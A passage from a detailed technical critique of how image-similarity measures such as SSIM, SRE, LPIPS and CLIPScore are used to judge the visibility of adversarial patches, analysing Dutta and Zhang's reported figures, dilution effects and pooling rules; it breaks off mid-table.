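The cosine is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The formula replaces negative cosines with zero, although Hessel and colleagues never observed any. A cosine of 0.3 gives a score of 0.75.

The factor 2.5 makes the scores easier to read. In Hessel and colleagues' data, the cosine between a picture and a caption ranged from about 0 to about 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches this range to about 0 to 1. The factor does not affect which caption scores higher. Hessel and colleagues add that it suits only ViT-B/32 and that scores above 1 are possible.

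CLIPScore works well as a measure of captions. On one collection of expert ratings, it agreed with people better than any earlier measure in the comparison, even though those measures all had access to human-written captions. In another test, Hessel and colleagues paired a correct caption with a copy that had one wrong noun, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". CLIPScore gave the correct caption the higher score for 87.2% of pictures. CLIPScore therefore responds to what a picture shows, but the test did not examine whether it responds to faint changes in the picture's appearance.

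### From captions to pairs of images

Dutta and Zhang cite Hessel and colleagues but use CLIPScore differently, to compare an altered image with its original, which turns a reference-free measure into a full-reference one. They give no formula for this use, and the original formula does not cover it because that formula requires a caption.

The published values suggest that they computed

CLIPScore for two images = 100 × cos(v, v̂)

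where v and v̂ are the embeddings of the clean and altered images. This is an inference from their numbers. Their highest score is 99.13, for whole images in which a nearly invisible circular patch covers 11% of the area. Two nearly identical images should have a cosine just below 1, so the formula fits. With the factor 2.5, they would score close to 2.5, or 250 on a scale where the cosine counts as a percentage.

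Comparing images in this way is common. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, define the similarity of two images as the cosine of their CLIP embeddings, with no factor of 2.5. In a variant of their score that uses human-written captions, Hessel and colleagues also omit the factor from the cosine between two captions, though they apply it to the cosine between picture and caption.

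Dutta and Zhang also do not say which version of CLIP they used in the patch study, and cosines from different versions may not be comparable. They describe both LPIPS and CLIPScore as based on convolutional networks. That is true of LPIPS, but CLIP's image network is convolutional in some versions and a transformer in others, such as ViT-B/32, so their description of CLIPScore may be accurate or imprecise.

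The other open detail is how they prepared the attacked region for the local score. If they used ViT-B/32, they had to turn an 84 × 84 pixel region into a 224 × 224 input. Enlarging the region would make every detail almost three times as wide. Padding it with a plain border would keep the details the same size but give both images a large identical area. The two methods could give different scores for the same patch.

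A cosine also compresses small differences. Croce and colleagues convert it into √(1 − cos), which behaves more like an ordinary distance. On this scale, scores of 99, 96 and 84 correspond to distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so a drop of only three points, from 99 to 96, doubles the distance between the embeddings.

Croce and colleagues call this distance a pseudometric, meaning that two different images can be at distance zero. LPIPS can in principle also give two different images a distance of zero, as the third row of the toy table suggests. A perfect score on a learned measure is therefore weaker evidence that the pixels match than a perfect SSIM. This can be an advantage for judging visibility, because people cannot see every pixel difference either.

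### Why unrelated images do not score zero

*Mind the Gap* (2022) finds that CLIP's embeddings lie within a narrow cone, so the average cosine between two embeddings is well above zero. The paper finds the same effect in networks with random weights, even when the inputs are random noise, so training is not the only cause.

The patch study shows roughly how low CLIPScore goes in practice. Brown's patch, which Dutta and Zhang call Google Patch, and LaVAN replace the attacked region with a pattern that has almost nothing in common with the original. On ImageNet photographs, their local SSIM is 0.01 or less, but their local CLIPScore is between 32.5 and 33.3 for all four victim models. On photographs of faces, their local CLIPScore is between about 36 and 42. A local CLIPScore of 33 therefore does not mean that a third of the original content survives.

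A cosine of 0.33 between a picture and a caption suggests that the caption is good. It is near the top of the range that Hessel and colleagues observed, and their formula converts it to a CLIPScore of about 0.83. The same cosine between two pictures, however, suggests that they have little in common.

CLIP places images and captions in two separate regions of its embedding space, so even a picture and its own caption are some distance apart. This separation is called the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* explains that the image and text networks map their inputs into different narrow cones before training, and that the training method preserves the separation. Other researchers have attributed the gap to the training objective itself, mismatched pairs, too little training or biased data, according to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025). Whatever the cause, image–image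 scores should not be judged by the standards for image–caption scores.

### What CLIP's features keep and discard

CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Training moved each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. It never directly compared two images, so two images end up with similar embeddings mainly if similar captions would suit them.

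CLIP's training rewards the image network for keeping whatever helps to match a picture with its caption, such as the objects, setting and activity, but does little to preserve details that captions rarely include. A caption may describe a door as red, but is unlikely to specify the exact shade or describe faint grain in the paint. The network also has to compress the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 pixel colour picture into an embedding of only 512. CLIPScore may therefore miss fine noise or a slight colour shift that a person could see.

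The training method makes such losses plausible but does not prove that they occur, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Croce and colleagues tested CLIP on two datasets of human judgements about which of two images is more like a third. In NIGHTS, where the images differ in features such as pose, shape, number of objects and foreground colour, ViT-B/32 matched people's choices in 85.1% of cases. It matched them in 69.1% of cases in BAPPS, the dataset used to develop LPIPS, where the differences are mostly low-level distortions such as noise and blur.

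The lower figure partly reflects a harder task. According to Zhang and colleagues, people agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time on BAPPS, and SSIM reached 63.1%. ViT-B/32 must therefore keep a fair amount of information about noise, blur and colour. A larger version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, reached only 65.6%, so a bigger network does not necessarily keep more. In both collections, the task is to choose which of two images is closer to a third, which is easier for a measure than deciding whether a person would notice a single faint change.

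CLIP can also react strongly to patterns that people barely notice. Croce and colleagues retrained its image network to keep the embedding nearly the same when an attacker changed pixels by up to 4/255. For ViT-B/32, agreement with human judgments rose from 85.1% to 91.1% on NIGHTS and from 69.1% to 74.1% on BAPPS, although neither test set contained attacks. These gains suggest that CLIP's main problem is not a loss of fine detail, since making it less sensitive to small changes should then have lowered agreement.

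Another experiment adjusted a plain grey image until its CLIP embedding pointed in nearly the same direction as that of a chosen photograph. The result looked like noise with the ordinary network, but showed recognisable content from the photograph with the retrained one. Two images can thus have a high CLIPScore even though a person would see no resemblance. Such pairs are unlikely to arise by chance, and an attack that starts from the clean image and targets a different model is not optimised to produce one.

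For adversarial patches, the opposite error is more likely. An attacker designs a patch to change the victim model's features, and the same pattern may also disturb CLIP. The score would then fall even if people could not see the patch, so a low CLIPScore is not by itself evidence that a patch is visible.

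## Why the whole image and the attacked region are scored separately

A patch leaves most of the image identical to the original. A score averaged over the whole image therefore combines a few poor values with many perfect ones, and it can look excellent even when the patch is obvious. Dutta and Zhang report only the local SSIM and LPIPS in their main comparison and put the global scores in the supplement. Comparing the two sets shows how much averaging over the whole image masks the patch's effect on each measure.

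### Dilution in SSIM

The SSIM of an image is usually an average over window positions, and every window wholly outside the patch scores exactly 1. If we ignore the windows that cross the patch's outline, a fraction 1 − a of the positions score 1, and the remaining fraction a have an average equal to the local score:

global ≈ (1 − a) × 1 + a × local = 1 − a(1 − local)

When a = 0.14, global SSIM falls by only about a seventh as much as local SSIM. A patch unrelated to the pixels it replaces has a local SSIM near 0 but a global SSIM of about 0.86. If the same patch covered only 2% of the image, its global SSIM would be about 0.98.

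Brown's patch and LaVAN, with a local SSIM of 0.01 or less on ImageNet photographs, come close to this extreme. Dutta and Zhang report a global SSIM of 0.82 or 0.83 for both. These values are slightly below 0.86 because some SSIM windows cross the patch's outline. An 11 × 11 window overlaps an 84 × 84 patch whenever its centre lies within a 94 × 94 square, which contains 8,836 positions, compared with 7,056 in the patch itself. If the windows at all 8,836 positions scored 0, the global SSIM would be 1 − 8,836/50,176, or 0.82.

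Even a slight overlap with a high-contrast patch can sharply lower a window's SSIM score. Suppose a clean window has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the patch replaces two of its eleven columns with random black and white pixels. The window's variance rises from 400 to about 3,400, while its covariance with the clean window falls to about 330. With equal pixel weights, SSIM drops to 0.18, although more than four-fifths of the pixels are unchanged.

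The lowest possible global score also depends on the software. Venkataramanan and colleagues list some programs, including FFmpeg and TensorFlow, that use only windows that fit entirely inside the image, and others, including scikit-image, that extend the image at its borders. Programs of the first kind have 214 × 214 window positions in a 224 × 224 image, so the same patch could lower their average score to 0.81.

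UIQ is diluted in the same way, but its reported global values are mostly 0.01 or 0.02 lower than the formula and the edge windows predict. One possible cause is that UIQ is undefined in uniform windows, such as those in a blank sky, even where the two images are identical. A program must either leave these windows out of the average or give them an arbitrary score.

Rearranging the SSIM formula gives a rough local score for papers that report only the global one:

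local ≈ 1 − (1 − global) / a

A global SSIM of 0.99 implies a local score of about 0.93 for a patch covering 14% of the image, but only 0.5 for one covering 2%. The estimate for the smaller patch is very uncertain because a published 0.99 may have been rounded from anywhere between 0.985 and 0.995, so the local score could be between 0.25 and 0.75.

### A fixed offset in SRE

SRE uses no windows, so its dilution formula is exact for a single image. Let E be the sum of all squared pixel differences and n the number of pixel values in the image. The global MSE is E/n. All of the error lies inside the patch, so the local MSE divides the same E by only a × n values, which makes it 1/a times as large. Substituting both into the definition of SRE gives

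global SRE = local SRE − 10 log₁₀(a) + 20 log₁₀(μ_image / μ_region)

where μ_image is the mean brightness of the clean image and μ_region is the mean brightness of the clean region under the patch. The middle term raises the global score by 17.0 dB when a = 0.02 and by 8.5 dB when a = 0.14. The last term is zero if the region is as bright as the image as a whole, positive if it is darker and negative if it is brighter.

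For patches of the same size, dilution therefore shrinks the differences between SSIM scores but largely preserves those between SRE scores, because global SRE is the local score plus a nearly constant amount. For example, two patches that each cover 14% of the image and have local SSIM scores of 0.94 and 0.97 have global scores only 0.004 apart, a difference too small to show reliably when a paper rounds to two decimal places.

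Two of the global SREs that Dutta and Zhang report are probably misprints. Both are for face photographs attacked with GDPA, which blends a computer-generated pattern into the picture. The local SREs are 21.46 and 21.99 dB, but the global ones are 55.50 and 56.73 dB. Under the SRE formula, gaps of 34 dB or more would require the attacked region to be about a twentieth as bright as the whole picture. Both global figures are also identical to the local CLIPScores for the same results, so they are probably copying errors. The correct values should be near 30 dB.

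### A patch that grows from 2% to 14% of the image

Dutta and Zhang ran their own attack on ImageNet photographs with seven patch sizes and a Swin Transformer Base as the victim model. The last two columns show the reported difference between global and local SRE and, for comparison, −10 log₁₀(a).

| Area share | Attack success rate | Local SSIM | Global SSIM | Local SRE (dB) | Global SRE (dB) | Reported gap (dB) | Predicted gap (dB) |
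|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72.2% | 0.640 | 0.992 | 21.07 | 38.10 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| 4% | 90.7% | 0.784 | 0.991 | 23.32 | 37.68 | 14.4 | 14.0 |
| 6% | 94.2% | 0.854 | 0.991 | 25.02 | 37.86 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| 8% | 97.3% | 0.896 | 0.991 | 26.77 | 38.14 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| 10% | 98.1% | 0.920 | 0.992 | 27.90 | 38.31 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| 12% | 99.0% | 0.934 | 0.992 | 28.90 | 38.46 | 9.6 | 9.2 |
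| 14% | 99.4% | 0.970 | 0.994 | 31.30 | 40.10 | 8.8 | 8.5 |

The predicted gaps are close to the reported ones. The largest discrepancy, 0.6 dB at 6%, would arise if the attacked regions were on average about 7% darker than the images around them. The SSIM formula's predictions are also close, within 0.002 of every reported global value.

Patch size has a large effect on the local scores. As the patch grows, local SSIM rises from 0.64 to 0.97, and the typical error inside the patch falls from about 9% of the region's mean brightness to about 3%. Global SSIM stays between 0.991 and 0.994. A reader with only the global scores would conclude that patch size barely affects how well the altered image matches the original.

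Global SSIM stays flat because a larger patch alters more of the picture but alters each part less. For patch sizes between 2% and 12%, global SRE varies by less than 0.8 dB, so the total squared error varies by no more than about 20%. The attack apparently needs a similar total change at each of these sizes, and a larger patch spreads it more thinly. Dutta and Zhang had predicted that larger patches would be less noticeable for this reason.

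The 14% row probably exaggerates the trend. Its figures are identical to those of the main experiment, and the jump from the 12% row is larger than the earlier steps would suggest. In another experiment with the same victim model, Dutta and Zhang varied the weight of the penalty on visible changes. The SRE gap there is again 8.8 dB, which suggests a 14% patch, but the local SSIM is only 0.943 to 0.946. Those values would continue the trend smoothly, so patch size alone may raise local SSIM to about 0.95, not 0.97.

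Running the attack longer has a similarly small effect on the global score. With 6% patches, going from 500 to 3,500 update steps raised the success rate from 86.0% to 98.6% and lowered local SSIM from 0.870 to 0.834. Global SSIM fell only from 0.992 to 0.990.

*Rethinking Perceptual Similarity for Remote Sensing* (2026), which tests similarity measures on satellite images, describes how a measure can rank levels of damage correctly and still be of little use if the full range of damage changes the score no more than ordinary differences between scenes do. Global SSIM does worse on these patches because it ranks their sizes in a different order from the local score.

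### Why LPIPS and CLIPScore do not dilute in the same way

If LPIPS and CLIPScore were diluted in the same way as SSIM, the global LPIPS would be a × local LPIPS, and the global CLIPScore would be 100 − a(100 − local CLIPScore). The table compares these predictions with the values Dutta and Zhang report for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Attack | SSIM: predicted | SSIM: reported | LPIPS: predicted | LPIPS: reported | CLIPScore: predicted | CLIPScore: reported |
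|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Patch (Brown's patch) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| LaVAN | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| GDPA | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 95.1 | 87.1 |
| MPGD | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| Dutta and Zhang's patch | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 97.8 | 96.5 |

For Google Patch, the reported global LPIPS is almost twice the predicted value, and the global CLIPScore is more than 16 points lower than predicted. CLIPScore's floor of about 33 for unrelated regions does not explain the lower score, because even a local score of 0 would give a global score of 86 after dilution.

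LPIPS averages over positions, but many of the features it averages depend on pixels well beyond their own position. In AlexNet, each first-layer feature depends on an 11 × 11 square of pixels, the size of an SSIM window, and each fifth-layer feature depends on a 163 × 163 square. An 84 × 84 patch in the middle of a 224 × 224 image can therefore affect first-layer features over about 18% of the image and fifth-layer features everywhere. Dutta and Zhang may have used another network, but deep features in VGG also depend on similarly large areas.

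CLIPScore uses a single embedding for each whole image, and that embedding need not change in proportion to the altered area. If Dutta and Zhang used ViT-B/32, an 84 × 84 patch would overlap 9 to 16 of the 49 squares in the network's grid, and later layers would mix information from those squares with information from the rest.

CLIP's training on captions may also explain the large drop, since a caption for a photograph containing a large garish pattern might well mention the pattern. Dutta and Zhang's own patch changes little that a caption would describe, and its CLIPScore is only 1.3 points below the prediction. The figures fit this explanation, but they cannot distinguish a change in what the picture shows from other disturbances to CLIP's features.

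For subtle patches, the learned measures can be as uninformative as SSIM at the global scale. In the patch-size experiment, local CLIPScore rises from 70.0 to 89.3 as the patch grows, but global CLIPScore stays between 98.0 and 98.4. Local LPIPS falls from 0.413 to 0.070, while global LPIPS only goes from 0.014 to 0.010. (The supplement gives a local LPIPS of 0.024 for the 6% patch, which looks like a misprint for about 0.24, since its neighbours are 0.308 and 0.183.)

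Global LPIPS can be higher or lower than simple dilution predicts. At 2%, the reported value is 0.014 against a predicted 0.008, but at 12% it is 0.011 against a predicted 0.015. A network produces different features for a cropped region than for the same region inside the full picture, so the local score is not simply one part of the global average. A local LPIPS or CLIPScore therefore cannot be reliably recovered from a global one.

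### What a local score misses

Local scores compare only the cropped region before and after the attack, so they don't depend on what surrounds the patch. But people see the patch in its surroundings, which can make it easier or harder to notice.

The clearest omission from a score of the cropped patch is the seam, the line where the patch meets the rest of the picture. In the earlier example of a square ten levels brighter on a nearly flat wall, cropping an 84 × 84 pixel square and scoring only the crop gives an SSIM of 0.995. The seam would reveal the square to a viewer, but no SSIM window in the crop crosses it.

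A program could instead compute the SSIM map for the whole image and average it over the square. Windows centred just inside the edge would include some of the wall outside, and with equally weighted pixels the local score would be about 0.95. The global score would be about 0.985, and roughly half the total loss in SSIM would come from windows centred outside the square. Dutta and Zhang describe the local score only as the similarity within the attacked region, which could mean either calculation.

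The choice matters more for small patches. When an 11 × 11 window is centred on a pixel within the five outermost rows or columns on any side of a crop, part of the window falls outside the crop. These border pixels make up 22% of an 84 × 84 crop but more than half of a 32 × 32 crop, which is about the size of the 2% patch.

A crop also leaves out contrast with the surroundings. A slight shift towards yellow may go unnoticed on a wall with many tints but stand out on a plain white one, even if the cropped pixels are identical. A crop doesn't show whether an object belongs in the scene either. If an attack makes a stone look like a loaf of bread, the local CLIPScore is the same whether the stone is on a mountain path or a bakery counter.

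Local scores do not account for the size of a patch either. If a 2% patch and a 14% patch both have a local SSIM of 0.90, the larger one has more altered area for an observer to notice. Local scores also depend on where the region's boundary is drawn. Dutta and Zhang also tested a circular patch 84 pixels across and report a local SSIM of 0.95, but they do not say which region they scored. If they scored a square drawn around the circle, the 21% of its pixels that were unaltered would have raised the score.

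### What only a global score can catch

A global score includes changes outside the region that the attacker claims to have altered, which a local score leaves out. For example, an attack's soft edge may extend past the mask, or saving the finished image in a format such as JPEG may change pixels throughout.

On ImageNet, MPGD may have changed some pixels outside the scored region. Its local SSIM is between 0.79 and 0.81, which should give a global score of about 0.97, but the reported values are 0.94 and 0.95. The global loss is about twice the predicted size, more than windows crossing the region's outline can readily explain. Changes outside the region would also shrink the gap between global and local SRE, and MPGD's gaps are only 6.4 to 8.3 dB instead of 8.5. Attacked regions brighter than the rest of their images would shrink the gap too, so this is only a possible explanation. On face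 photographs, MPGD's global SSIM loss is not consistently larger than predicted.

With the learned measures, a global score can also reflect the patch's effect on the picture as a whole. Google Patch and LaVAN lower the global CLIPScore far more than their area would suggest, which a comparison of crops could not show. Global SSIM and SRE add much less. Apart from changes outside the patch, global SSIM adds only the seam at the patch's edge, which it dilutes by averaging over the whole image, and global SRE adds only the size of the patch and the brightness of the image.

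### Weighting the worst regions instead of averaging

Image-quality researchers identified the problem with averaging quality over a whole image long before anyone claimed to have made an invisible patch. Wang and Shang (2006), in *Spatial Pooling Strategies for Perceptual Image Quality Assessment*, note that when a small region has very annoying flaws and the rest is good, people pay more attention to the bad region and rate the image lower than the average of its quality map. Several pooling rules try to account for this by giving poor regions more weight.

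*Information Content Weighting for Perceptual Image Quality Assessment* (Wang and Li, 2011) reviews the main kinds of pooling. Minkowski pooling raises each local error to a power p before averaging, so large errors dominate, and at very high p the worst point alone determines the score. Other methods use only the worst 5% or 6% of the map, or give more weight to places likely to attract attention, such as faces. Venkataramanan and colleagues recommend the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the quality map divided by its mean.

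To simplify the calculation, the table assumes that SSIM has the same value everywhere inside a patch and ignores windows that cross the patch's outline. It applies four rules to the 2% patch (d = 0.36) and the 12% patch (d = 0.066) from the size experiment, where d is the local loss, 1 − SSIM. Higher values mean a worse match.

| Pooling rule | Value for one patch | 2% patch | 12% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
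| Plain average of the losses | a × d | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Minkowski with p = 4, followed by a fourth root | a^(1/4) × d | 0.135 | 0.039 |
| Coefficient of variation | d√(a(1 − a)) / (1 − ad) | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| Average of the worst 6% of positions | d, or d × a/0.06 if a is below 0.06 | 0.120 | 0.066 |

The two patches score almost equally under the plain average, but the larger one scores clearly better under the other three rules, which agrees with the local scores. This does not show which patch people would find harder to see, because Dutta and Zhang's human study did not compare patch sizes.

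Some of these rules can also fail to reflect how severe the damage is. The coefficient of variation is zero if damage lowers the score equally everywhere, even if the damage is severe. One published version of percentile pooling divides the worst 6% of SSIM values by 4,000, which makes them practically zero. If a patch affects less than 6% of the map, every altered value ends up close to zero, so the final score hardly depends on how visible the patch is.

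Tests against human ratings don't show that any one pooling rule is clearly best. Wang and Shang used LIVE, a collection of photographs damaged by compression, noise, blur and transmission errors, and measured how closely the scores from each rule matched the order of people's ratings. Minkowski pooling with p = 8 raised the average rank correlation by 0.064 when applied to simple pixel differences, but lowered it by 0.017 when applied to SSIM. SSIM already adjusts each error for the local texture, so it may benefit less from the pooling step, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

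Their preferred method gives more weight to windows with high variance in either image, on the theory that these contain more information and attract the eye. It raised the average correlation by 0.066 for pixel differences and 0.013 for SSIM. Wang and Li later found consistent gains from a more elaborate version on six sets of rated images. For a patch in a busy area, this weighting would partly offset the dilution, but the texture that gives the area more weight can also make the patch harder to see.

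Researchers disagree most about percentile pooling. The thesis *Spatial pooling strategies for image quality assessment* reports that giving more weight to poor regions significantly improved SSIM's agreement with viewers on LIVE. But Venkataramanan and colleagues found that percentile pooling did worse than the plain average on all four of their collections, two of images and two of video. They suggest that differences in implementation may explain the conflict. Their plotted results use divisors of at most 5, a much milder adjustment than dividing by 4,000.

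The same study found that the best rule depends on the collection. On LIVE, the rank correlation was 0.934 for the plain average and 0.931 for the coefficient of variation. On TID2013, which has 24 kinds of damage, it was 0.659 for the plain average, 0.718 for the coefficient of variation and 0.747 for Minkowski pooling with p = 4. Temel and AlRegib (2015), in *A Comparative Study of Quality and Content-Based Spatial Pooling Strategies*, compared eight rules on three collections and also found that no rule was consistently best. They concluded that pooling matters, but less than the choice of what to measure at each position.

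These tests provide little evidence about adversarial patches, because most of the damage in the collections covers the whole picture. Only one of TID2013's 24 kinds of damage consists of local blocks. More direct evidence comes from *Spatially Localized Image Degradation Embeddings for Image Quality Assessment* (2026), which tested full-reference measures on images with damage in limited areas and found that the scores were still heavily skewed towards high quality. The most sensitive measure was VIF, which estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, followed by LPIPS and then Enhanced SSIM, a version of SSIM that uses the coefficient of variation.

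LPIPS may benefit from a different pooling rule too. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) examined light-field images, which record a scene from many viewpoints. Scoring each image by its worst view instead of averaging over all views clearly improved LPIPS's agreement with human ratings. A bad view among good ones is similar to a bad region in a good picture, but the study did not test pooling over regions within an image.

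## How the five measures rank the same patches

In Dutta and Zhang's comparison, SSIM, UIQ, SRE and LPIPS almost always rank the attacks in the same order. CLIPScore usually gives that order too. It clearly differs in two places, but the figures behind one of those differences contradict each other.

### The design of the comparison

Dutta and Zhang attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each category, and 470 photographs of ten people from VGG Face, a face-recognition collection. They resized every photograph to 224 × 224 pixels and altered an 84 × 84 square in it.

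They used four victim models. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and the other two are the Tiny and Base sizes of the Swin Transformer, a newer design. For ImageNet they took the models with their published weights, and for faces they retrained each one on 3,178 other pictures of the same ten people. The wrong answer they wanted was "toaster" for ImageNet and, for faces, each of three people in turn: A. J. Buckley, Aamir Khan and Aaron Staton. This gives four sets of results for ImageNet and twelve for faces, and each set covers five attacks:

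- **Google Patch** is Brown's patch, a single conspicuous pattern that works on many different images.
- **LaVAN** computes a separate conspicuous pattern for each image.
- **GDPA** uses a neural network to generate a pattern and blends it into the picture.
- **MPGD** adjusts the pixels step by step and keeps every change within 16/255.
- **IAP** is Dutta and Zhang's own method, which chooses a busy place for the patch and sets no limit on the changes.

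The ranking depends partly on the settings. Dutta and Zhang set GDPA's visibility parameter to 0.4 as a compromise between attack success and concealment. A limit of 4/255 would have made MPGD's patches fainter and probably improved all its scores, but its attacks would have succeeded less often. Dutta and Zhang also do not say whether the similarity scores include failed attacks. This omission matters most for MPGD on faces, where the success rate against ResNet-50 fell to 52.5% for one target.

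### Where the measures agree

The table shows the ImageNet results with ResNet-50 as the victim model. Each cell gives the local score first and the global score second. Higher is better for every measure except LPIPS.

| Attack | Success rate | SSIM | UIQ | SRE (dB) | CLIPScore | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Patch | 99.1% | 0.01 / 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.81 | 14.20 / 22.90 | 33.0 / 74.1 | 0.74 / 0.18 |
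| LaVAN | 100% | 0.01 / 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.81 | 14.20 / 23.40 | 33.3 / 76.1 | 0.78 / 0.18 |
| GDPA | 93.7% | 0.35 / 0.92 | 0.33 / 0.91 | 19.80 / 28.40 | 65.2 / 87.1 | 0.57 / 0.09 |
| MPGD | 97.8% | 0.79 / 0.95 | 0.78 / 0.93 | 25.30 / 33.60 | 76.2 / 93.3 | 0.24 / 0.05 |
| IAP | 99.5% | 0.94 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 0.97 | 28.34 / 37.23 | 84.5 / 96.5 | 0.12 / 0.02 |

All five measures rank IAP first, MPGD second and GDPA third at both scales. Google Patch and LaVAN score worst, but which of the two is worse depends on the measure. Local SSIM, UIQ, SRE and LPIPS give this order in all sixteen sets of results, and local CLIPScore gives it in fourteen.

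The spacing between the attacks varies more across measures than their order does. By local LPIPS, GDPA is closer to Google Patch (0.17 away) than to MPGD (0.33 away). By local CLIPScore, it is much closer to MPGD (11 points away) than to Google Patch (32 points away). The two learned measures therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether GDPA's patches are nearly as bad as an unrelated pattern or nearly as good as faint noise.

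### What UIQ and SRE add to SSIM

UIQ adds little to the ranking. On ImageNet, its local scores are at most 0.06 below those of SSIM, and it does not change the order of GDPA, MPGD and IAP in any set of results.

SSIM and UIQ differ more on faces than on ImageNet. MPGD's local UIQ is at most 0.01 below its local SSIM on ImageNet, but 0.06 to 0.12 below it on faces. Smooth skin could explain this, because UIQ lacks the constants that limit SSIM's response to noise on flat surfaces. This explanation is tentative because many ImageNet photographs contain skies and walls, where the same effect should appear.

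UIQ is sometimes higher than SSIM, which the formulas almost rule out when both use the same window. With VGG16 as the victim model, the conspicuous patches on faces have a global SSIM of 0.81 or 0.82 and a global UIQ of 0.82 or slightly more. UIQ's standard window is 8 × 8 pixels and SSIM's is 11 × 11, so fewer UIQ windows touch the patch. If every window that touches the patch scores 0, the global UIQ should be 1 − 91²/217² = 0.824, which is close to the reported values.

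SRE can distinguish between attacks when their SSIMs are both close to zero. On ImageNet pictures with Swin Transformer Tiny as the victim, Google Patch and LaVAN have local SSIMs of 0.002 and 0.005 but local SREs of 11.80 and 14.13 dB. Under the standard SRE formula, Google Patch's typical error, as a fraction of the region's brightness, is about 30% larger than LaVAN's. On faces, with the same victim model and Aamir Khan as the target, the SREs are 10.11 and 16.31 dB, so Google Patch's error is about twice LaVAN's.

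This is because SSIM depends on covariance. When a high-contrast patch is unrelated to the pixels it replaces, the covariance is close to zero on average, so making the patch more garish can hardly lower the score. SRE keeps falling as the error grows, so it can still separate such patches, but this matters little for a claim of invisibility because both patches are plainly visible. LPIPS even reverses the order in the face example, with 0.78 for Google Patch and 0.85 for LaVAN.

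### SRE values that look too high

The SRE values for conspicuous patches also seem too high. An SRE of 14 dB means the typical error is only about 20% of the region's mean brightness, or 20 levels if the mean is 100. A pattern unrelated to the original should differ from it by much more. For example, if the clean region has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the patch's pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 255, the typical error is about 81 levels and the SRE is 1.8 dB.

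Dutta and Zhang's SSIM values support the same conclusion. If an unrelated patch on a region with a mean of 100 had a typical error of 20 levels, its local SSIM would be about 58.5 / (400 + 58.5) = 0.13, because the constant C₂ (58.5) would not be negligible. The reported value is 0.01, which requires the variances of the two images to add up to about 5,800. That corresponds to a typical error of 76 levels and an SRE of 2.4 dB.

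A different definition of signal strength would not close this gap. Dutta and Zhang describe SRE as the error relative to the signal's power, and they cite *Super-resolution of Sentinel-2 images* (Lanaras, Bioucas-Dias and colleagues, 2018), which is about sharpening the coarser bands of satellite pictures. *An Approach to Super-Resolution of Sentinel-2 Images Based on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes SRE as the error relative to the mean intensity of an image band. "Power" could mean the average of the squared pixel values instead of the square of their average, but for a region with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, that would raise SRE by only 1 dB.

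Their program most likely used a different formula or scaling. The gap of about 8.5 dB between local and global scores does not rule this out, because any formula that divides a total error by the number of pixels and then takes ten times the logarithm produces the same gap. The SRE values are therefore safer as a ranking than as a measure of error size, and percentages derived from them are provisional.

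### The same noise on photographs and on faces

MPGD has the same limit of 16/255 in both collections, so it is useful for comparing them. The table gives the range of its local scores over all victim models and targets.

| Images | SSIM | UIQ | SRE (dB) | CLIPScore | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.79–0.81 | 0.78–0.80 | 25.3–26.4 | 73.9–80.5 | 0.19–0.32 |
| Faces | 0.60–0.68 | 0.52–0.56 | 26.6–28.3 | 59.9–65.3 | 0.36–0.44 |

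The patches on faces match the originals slightly better than those on ImageNet photographs by SRE, but clearly worse by the other four measures. On those four, the ranges for faces and ImageNet photographs do not overlap.

Visual masking probably explains much of the difference. A cheek or forehead has less texture than most ImageNet scenes, so SSIM and UIQ give more weight to the same noise. LPIPS can behave similarly because it normalises its features. SRE does not account for texture, and its values may be higher on faces because the attacked regions are brighter. SRE alone would therefore mislead anyone trying to decide which of the two collections hides noise better.

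### Where CLIPScore disagrees

On ImageNet with VGG16 as the victim, MPGD has a local CLIPScore of 73.9 and IAP has 72.7. The other four measures all favour IAP:

| Attack | SSIM | UIQ | SRE (dB) | LPIPS | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPGD | 0.81 | 0.80 | 26.44 | 0.32 | 73.9 |
| IAP | 0.90 | 0.86 | 28.94 | 0.23 | 72.7 |

A difference of 1.2 points is small. When Dutta and Zhang changed only IAP's target, with ResNet-50 as the victim, local CLIPScore ranged from 84.5 for "toaster" to 86.8 for "iPod", a difference of 2.3 points. They don't report how much the scores varied across the 1,000 ImageNet pictures, so we can't tell whether the 1.2-point difference is consistent.

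IAP's local CLIPScore falls from 84.5 with ResNet-50 to 72.7 with VGG16, while its local SSIM falls only from 0.94 to 0.90. The patterns that fool VGG16 may disturb CLIP's features more than their visibility would suggest. At the global scale, CLIPScore follows the usual order, with IAP (95.1) above MPGD (94.0).

With Swin Transformer Base as the victim, a circular version of IAP's patch also has a better local CLIPScore than the usual square (91.5 compared with 89.3), but its local SSIM, UIQ, SRE and LPIPS are all worse. The circle covers 11% of the picture and the square 14%. Unaltered corners in a square crop could have raised the circle's CLIPScore, but they should have improved its other scores too.

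On faces, with Swin Transformer Base as the victim and Aamir Khan as the target, local CLIPScore ranks GDPA first (65.9), MPGD second (61.2) and IAP last (61.0). The other four measures rank the three attacks in the opposite order. MPGD and IAP differ by only 0.2 points on local CLIPScore, so the measures disagree mainly about GDPA.

GDPA's figures for this target are inconsistent with each other. The next table compares them with GDPA's figures for the other two targets on the same victim model, again with the local score first.

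| GDPA's target | SSIM | SRE (dB) | LPIPS | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
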